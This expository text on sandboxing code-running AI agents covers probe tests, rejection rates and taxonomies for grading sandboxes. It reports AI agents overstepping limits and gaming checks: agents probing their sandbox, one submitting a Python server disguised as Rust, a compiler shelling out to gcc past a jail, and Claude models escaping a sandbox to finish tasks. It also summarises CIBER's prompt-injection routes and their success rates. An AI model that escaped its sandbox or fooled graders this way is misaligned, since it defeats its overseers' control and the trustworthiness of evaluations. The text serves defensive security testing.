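Experimenters sometimes deliberately limit what an agent can express. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) compared ways of controlling an agent that can make up to 100 model calls on a problem. One baseline was the recursive language model described earlier, which keeps its input in a Python variable and writes code that calls another model on parts of it.

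In these tests, the baseline often solved the problem directly in Python. The other agents couldn't run code on the same problems, so the comparison was unfair to them. Python also made the budget meaningless, because a program could do any amount of calculation without using a model call.

Dahal and colleagues first rejected any block of code that didn't call another model. The baseline added dummy calls and kept solving the problem in Python. The researchers then used a syntax-tree allowlist to remove most of the language. The code could still store values, cut up text, join strings, test whether two values were equal and call another model. It couldn't define functions or use loops, `if` statements, arithmetic, imports or comparisons such as "greater than".

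If the shop's orders were in a text variable called `context`, this program would pass:

```python
part = context[0:20000]
reply = llm_query(f"List the delay of each order in days:\n{part}")
print(reply)
```

The original five lines would fail at the import, and the sandbox would also forbid subtracting the dates. Another model would have to do the subtraction, and that call would count towards the budget.

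Claude Opus 4.8 didn't adapt to these rules on LongCoT-mini, a set of 507 long problems in subjects such as logic, chess and chemistry. It kept trying to compute in the workspace instead of dividing up the problem. Dahal and colleagues therefore reported its score from the unrestricted version and marked it with an asterisk. The other eight combinations of model and test used the stripped workspace.

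The model's persistence is understandable, since the hard part of these problems is keeping track of many small steps, which Python does well. Even with full Python, the baseline scored 64.3%, below the 66.5% of Dahal and colleagues' own design, which had no Python. That exception therefore doesn't exaggerate their design's advantage. But they report only one version of the baseline for each combination, so we can't tell from the scores how much the stripped workspace reduced performance.

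An experimenter might accept restrictions that hurt the agent by an unknown amount because the experiment was meant to test how well each design uses its model calls. If most of the work happens in Python, the number of calls is a poor measure of that. But the restrictions also make the baseline different from the system its designers proposed, so eight of the nine scores are weak evidence of how well that system would do in ordinary use.

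In the same study, Dahal and colleagues tested two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, on rebuilding a program from its behaviour. They turned off the agents' own tools and made them do everything, including editing files, through a single shell command tool. The workers in the researchers' own agents used the same shell, so the restriction was even-handed. It might still have put the commercial agents at a disadvantage, because their developers designed them to use the tools that were turned off.

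### How often do the checks get in the way?

Published rates of rejection are low, although the studies count different things.

| Study | What the host did | How often |
|---|---|---:|
| DrugClaw | Rejected a program before running it | Under 1% of programs |
| DrugClaw | Stopped a call that took too long | Under 0.5% of calls |
| Lehmann, networks with a fixed set of operations | Rejected a network that used other operations | 11 of 608 (1.8%) |
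| Lehmann, all delivered networks | Recorded a suspicious feature without rejecting | 210 of 3,719 (5.6%) |
| Lehmann, game players told not to search | Recorded a suspicious feature without rejecting | 56 of 138 (41%) |

Wang and colleagues' rates for DrugClaw, the medicines agent, are low partly because its programs are short and each one queries a single database. But DrugClaw makes about five calls per question in its more thorough mode, so even rates just under the two limits could affect up to 8% of questions. In those cases, a standard query replaces the program and may lack a filter that the program would have applied.

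Under a stricter policy that treated each of Lehmann's flags as a rejection, about one network in eighteen would have scored zero.

Rejecting flagged programs would have been much worse for the game players. The check looked for features such as queues, which programs often use to search through possible moves. But queues are also a normal way to measure distances and find connected regions in the current picture, both of which the prompt allowed. Among the four strongest models, flagged players solved 38% of episodes and the others 44%, so the flagged players had no visible advantage.

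None of these rates includes programs that a model avoided writing because of the rules. A model told that `while` is forbidden may write a clumsier program that passes, and the log will not record that the rule had any effect.

The audits of Avalon-M1, which trains teams of agents, counted environments rather than programs. Zarov and colleagues fixed 23 of the 147 environments because these hid results from the agents or wrongly blocked their work. Leaked reference answers were more common, so the project's rules were too loose more often than too strict.

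### What happens after a refusal?

A refusal costs less if the model can repair its program. Suppose the shop uses Monty, the small Python interpreter that starts with no outside access, and stores its dates as day numbers. The model writes this function to collect the delays:

```python
def delays(orders):
    for order in orders:
        yield order["delivered"] - order["promised"]
```

The word `yield` makes this a generator function, which hands over its results one at a time, and Monty doesn't support those. If the error names the unsupported feature, the model can collect the same results in a list:

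```python
def delays(orders):
    result = []
    for order in orders:
        result.append(order["delivered"] - order["promised"])
    return result
```

The repair takes one more turn. If the host had returned only "program rejected", the model might have spent several turns looking for a spelling mistake or a problem with the data.

Developers can avoid some refusals by listing the rules in the prompt. Dahal and colleagues did this for the stripped workspace, and every refusal also listed the functions the model could use instead. In their program-rebuilding test, they warned agents in the prompt that package installation commands would fail and gave examples, which should save agents from trying each one.

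There seem to be no published direct measurements of how often models recover after their code is refused. DrugClaw can't provide one because its host switches to the standard query without asking the model to try again.

Lehmann's experiment with a fixed set of operations comes closer to measuring a recovery rate. The models could resubmit up to three times after feedback. The host rejected 11 networks for using operations outside the set, but all 240 sessions ended with a valid network. This is encouraging but not quite a recovery rate, because the host kept the best network from each session, which may sometimes have been one submitted before the rejection. GlucoAgent's model corrected every rejected forecast, but nearly always by fixing a wrong reference, which is easier than replacing an unsupported feature.

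Good error messages weren't enough in the stripped workspace. Claude Opus 4.8 kept trying to compute even though its prompt stated the rules and every refusal listed the permitted functions. A generator is easy to replace in Monty, but the only substitute for arithmetic in the stripped workspace was asking another model. If a model repeatedly makes the same forbidden request, a clearer message is unlikely to help, and the developer should probably allow the operation or provide a host function for it.

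## How can one tell whether a sandbox works?

The basic test of a sandbox is to run harmless programs that try to break its rules, before any rollout, and check that each attempt fails. Permitting another operation or adding a host function may open an unintended gap. Reading the configuration won't always reveal the gap, because a setting may never have taken effect.

### Probes for the order sandbox

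Suppose the shop uses a sandbox like GlucoAgent's. Its programs can read `/input/orders.csv`, write in `/work` and call `region_of`, and each gets 512 MiB of memory and 8 seconds. The host could run these probes:

| Probe | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Read a decoy file in the host's home directory | "File not found" error |
| Open `/input/orders.csv` for appending, but add nothing | Read-only error |
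| Create an empty file in the folder that holds Python's packages | Read-only error |
| Connect to a test server that the shop runs | "Network unreachable" error |
| Look for a decoy password in the environment variables | No such variable |
| Request 600 MiB of memory | `MemoryError` |
| Write a 2 MiB file in `/work`, where the limit is 1 MiB | "File too large" error |
| Wait for 10 seconds | The host stops the program after 8 |
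| Start a second Python process and repeat the file and network probes | The same errors |
| Call `region_of` with text that isn't a postcode | "Not a postcode" error |

None of these would do damage in a broken sandbox, because the decoys contain only random text and 600 MiB is a small amount of memory for most servers.

A failure counts only if the sandbox caused it. If the test server is down, the connection fails on an unprotected machine too, so the host should first contact the server and read the decoy file from outside. Each probe should also accept only the error it expects:

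```python
def blocked(action, expected):
    try:
        action()
    except expected:
        return True
    return False
```

A misspelled name in the probe would raise a `NameError`. This function doesn't catch it, so the error would reach the host and show that the probe itself is faulty.

The host also needs to test that permitted operations work, because a sandbox without pandas would pass every probe in the table but be useless to the shop. The host could run the five-line program on a few orders with known medians, save and reread a file in `/work`, and look up a known postcode. Most of these tests take milliseconds, so they can run before every rollout. The timer probe takes 8 seconds, so the host might run it only when the sandbox changes.

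In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks under restrictions common in companies. The strictest rules combined a network allowlist with a mostly read-only filesystem and no administrator rights. Probes checked every restriction before each run, and if one wasn't active, the researchers discarded the attempt and repeated it.

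To see which tasks were still possible, researchers reran each task's reference solution under the strictest rules. The solutions still worked for 50 of the 89 tasks. The researchers wrote new solutions that obeyed the rules for another 32, and concluded that the remaining seven were impossible. The agents' success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. The seven impossible tasks can account for at most 7.9 points, so at least 10 points of the largest drop came from tasks that could still be solved.

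### SandboxEval's 51 tests

In *SandboxEval*, Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025) give a longer list of tests for Linux sandboxes. They wrote the tests by hand in Python after tests written by small language models proved mostly unusable.

| Category | Tests | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Finding information | 19 | List the users, environment variables or files |
| Changing the filesystem | 17 | Rename or delete a file, or change its owner |
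| Communicating with the outside | 8 | Request a web page, send an email |
| Dangerous operations | 7 | Fill the disk, shut down the machine |

Some of these actions would cause real damage if the sandbox failed, so Rabin and colleagues used substitutes. Instead of changing a file, for example, a test can check whether the code has permission to change it. They acknowledge that a substitute indicates a risk but doesn't guarantee how the real action would turn out.

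Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems, runs untrusted code as an ordinary user in a gVisor container, with read-only data and almost no network access. In the tests, it blocked every attempt at outside communication and every dangerous operation. On a research laptop, all the communication tests succeeded, as did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine. The laptop was a useful control because it showed that those tests work when nothing blocks them.

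The tests also found that code on Dyff could read environment variables containing keys and internal addresses. This led to a review of whether the code needed those variables.

Rabin and colleagues record an action as denied if it causes a permission error or doesn't return the expected result. This is a weakness in the scoring, since a test that failed because a package was missing would presumably count as denied.

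A fixed list of tests also finds only the problems its writers thought of. Someone testing smolagents could have confirmed that it blocked `open` and still missed the gaps behind its two vulnerabilities in 2025.

### CIBER's attacks on whole agents

SandboxEval tests the environment without a model, while Ba, Li and Li (2026) attack the whole agent in *CIBER*. They tried to make agents carry out 25 harmful scenarios from an earlier test set, such as deleting files or reading sensitive ones. They delivered the instructions through the user's request, altered programs or tool results, an invented conversation history, or a hidden rule in the system prompt. The tests covered 57,000 cases across six models, two interpreters and three ways of wording the attacks.

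An agent may say it refuses to run harmful code and then run it anyway. Ba and colleagues therefore inspect the container after each case, for instance by comparing files with earlier copies and listing the running processes. They count an attack as successful if the agent did something harmful inside its container, even if the code never escaped.

Open Interpreter, one of the two systems, lets the model use the terminal without any checks. The other, OpenCodeInterpreter, checks the syntax tree and runs programs in a sandbox. Ba and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo in both, so that the model was the same:

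| Route of the attack | Success in Open Interpreter | Success in OpenCodeInterpreter |
|---|---:|---:|
| User's request | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Altered program or tool result | 69.6% | 72.4% |
| Invented conversation history | 87.1% | 66.9% |
| Hidden rule in the system prompt | 28.5% | 38.0% |

Ba and colleagues conclude that the more secure design provides a "safety floor". That seems too strong, since the design clearly helped against only one attack route and did worse against two others, and the attacks' overall success rate fell only from 63% to 60%.

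The second row isn't a fair comparison, because Ba and colleagues replaced the model's program in OpenCodeInterpreter with a harmful one, so the model had no chance to refuse. The 72.4% of harmful programs that got through is therefore a direct measure of the restrictions. Some of those programs were harmful in ways that a sandbox can't be expected to stop, such as using weak encryption.

Attacks described step by step in ordinary English succeeded in 62.5% of cases, compared with 48.4% for attacks that supplied finished code. Ba and colleagues think the descriptions get around syntax checks because the model writes its own version of the code. This can only be part of the explanation, since half of the models ran in Open Interpreter, which has no such checks.

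GPT-5-mini had the lowest overall rate, 48.0%, in the unprotected Open Interpreter, where it refused more often than the other models. All six models are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

### The jail that never started

A protection can also be missing without anyone noticing, as happened with the bubblewrap jail in Avalon-M1's Redis task. The gVisor sandbox gives its administrator account only four of Linux's special permissions, and bubblewrap failed under that account. The grader then ran the submitted programs with access to the sandbox's whole filesystem, and Zarov and colleagues noticed only when an agent submitted a Python server disguised as a Rust program.

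The developers could have found the fault with one probe, a program that tried to read a decoy file outside the jail. They would have had to submit it through the grader, because a probe from the agent's own shell would have tested only the gVisor sandbox, which was working.

The Python server could run because a copy of Python remained in the sandbox's image, outside the folders that Linux searches for commands. Zarov and colleagues now scan the whole filesystem when they build the image, and they reject the image if any Python interpreter remains. The scan reads each file's header, so renaming the interpreter wouldn't hide it.

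Even a working jail may not cover all the code that runs. When the task was to write a C compiler, the grader ran the compiled programs outside the jail. One agent's compiler produced programs that called gcc, an existing compiler, to do the compiling. Zarov and colleagues now check these programs too and reject any that can start another process.

### Should grading continue without the jail?

If the jail fails, continuing the run without it may let a program earn a high score by cheating, but stopping the run lets an agent avoid a low score by deliberately breaking the jail.

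Suppose that four of eight rollouts are correct and four are wrong. With the usual normalization, each wrong rollout has an advantage of −1, so training discourages what the model did. If the model breaks the jail in a wrong rollout and the host excludes that rollout from training, nothing discourages the model from doing it again. The host could score the rollout as zero instead, but then a correct rollout would also get a zero if an accidental failure occurred during it.

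Zarov and colleagues can continue and just record the failure because the jail is only an additional protection. The gVisor sandbox still surrounds the program, and their checks of the source code and the build don't depend on the jail. Continuing would be a bad choice if the jail were the only barrier between the program and the host. The record should go only to the developers, since it would reveal to an agent that the jail was off.

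Davidovich and colleagues can safely stop an attempt when a probe fails because their probes run before the agent starts. The agent can't have caused the failure, and discarding the attempt loses little work. A developer could do the same for grading by moving the submitted program to a fresh sandbox and testing that sandbox's jail first. The agent couldn't have broken the new jail beforehand, although testing it wouldn't reveal what is built into the program.

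### What logs can show

SPEAR's 200 or so logged runs contain no escape attempts, but this is weak evidence even about SPEAR itself, and Lu and colleagues don't count the runs as a security evaluation. If an agent had a 1.5% chance of trying to escape in each run, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no attempts in 200 runs. The logs therefore can't rule out a rate close to 1.5%, which would mean about 1,500 attempts in 100,000 rollouts. Because no agent tried to escape, the logs also can't show whether the sandbox would have stopped an attempt.

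Avalon-M1's logs contain more evidence, because agents probed the platform in 25 environments. In one of these, a hacking exercise, they did so in 23 of 146 rollouts. Some agents tried to stop or inspect the program that runs their commands, and others moved system libraries. Each of these probes ended only the agent's own session, which is modest evidence that the sandbox works.

But a log helps only if somebody recognizes the attempt. In their audits, Zarov and colleagues look for known signs and examine only the best rollouts closely. They could therefore miss an unfamiliar trick in a rollout with an average score, much as Kundu's automatic search missed a breach.

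Good behaviour by one model is weak evidence of how a stronger one will behave. In CIBER, the attack with a hidden rule succeeded in at most 2.4% of cases when OpenCodeInterpreter used its own small models, but in 38.0% when it used GPT-3.5 Turbo. The small models had mostly failed to follow the hidden rule, so they had rarely tested the interpreter's protections.

Anthropic, whose Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, says that more capable models are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that larger models and models given more compute were better at escaping in SandboxEscapeBench, a test the institute introduced in March 2026 and has since updated. If SPEAR's developers replaced GPT-5.4 with a stronger model, they would therefore need new evidence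 that their sandbox works, even if the sandbox stayed the same.

### Grading sandboxes on a common scale

Developers can compare sandbox products using *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, which divides protection into seven layers and scores each layer separately for strength and granularity. The taxonomy appeared in March 2026 and is still open to community review.

Strength scores run from 0 to 4. A score of 1 means the code can ignore the restriction, 2 means other software enforces it, and 3 means the kernel enforces it and the code can't undo it. A score of 4 means that what an attacker would need doesn't exist inside the sandbox. Granularity scores run from 0 (no control) to 3 (separate rules for each resource).

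The table gives the scores for E2B, the hosted service that uses Firecracker, and for Anthropic's Claude Code on a user's own computer. The first digit of each score is strength, the second is granularity, and a dash means the product doesn't cover that layer.

| Layer | E2B | Claude Code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Separation from the host | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Resource limits | 4.2 | – |
| Files | 4.1 | 3.3 |
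| Network | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Passwords and keys | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Control of destructive actions | – | 2.3 |
| Logging | 1.1 | 2.2 |

E2B gets the top score for separation but only 1.1 for passwords, because it stores them in environment variables that the agent can read. The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if the file, network and password layers each score at least 2, so E2B alone doesn't qualify. Adding Warden, a policy tool that scores 2 for passwords, would meet the requirement, because a combination of products gets the higher score in each layer. Using the higher score assumes that every action passes through both products, which isn't true if a helper tool runs outside one of them.

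TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, praises the scale but notes that no layer covers what to do after an escape, such as replacing stolen passwords, and that the logging score doesn't measure how quickly a person learns of the problem. The author also tried to grade the sandbox from the July 2026 incident and found that the public accounts left out most of the necessary details.

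A more basic problem is that nearly all the published scores come from documentation rather than tests, as the same article points out. Avalon-M1's bubblewrap jail never started, but it would presumably have earned a 3 for separation if scored from its documentation.

The scale can also give a high score to a rule that covers the wrong files. Kundu's first profile for Claude's sandbox would probably have scored 3 for files because the operating system enforced it, even though it left the original Gemma model readable. The shop could use the grades to narrow down the products, but it would then have to run its own probes and the taxonomy's probe on the sandbox it set up.
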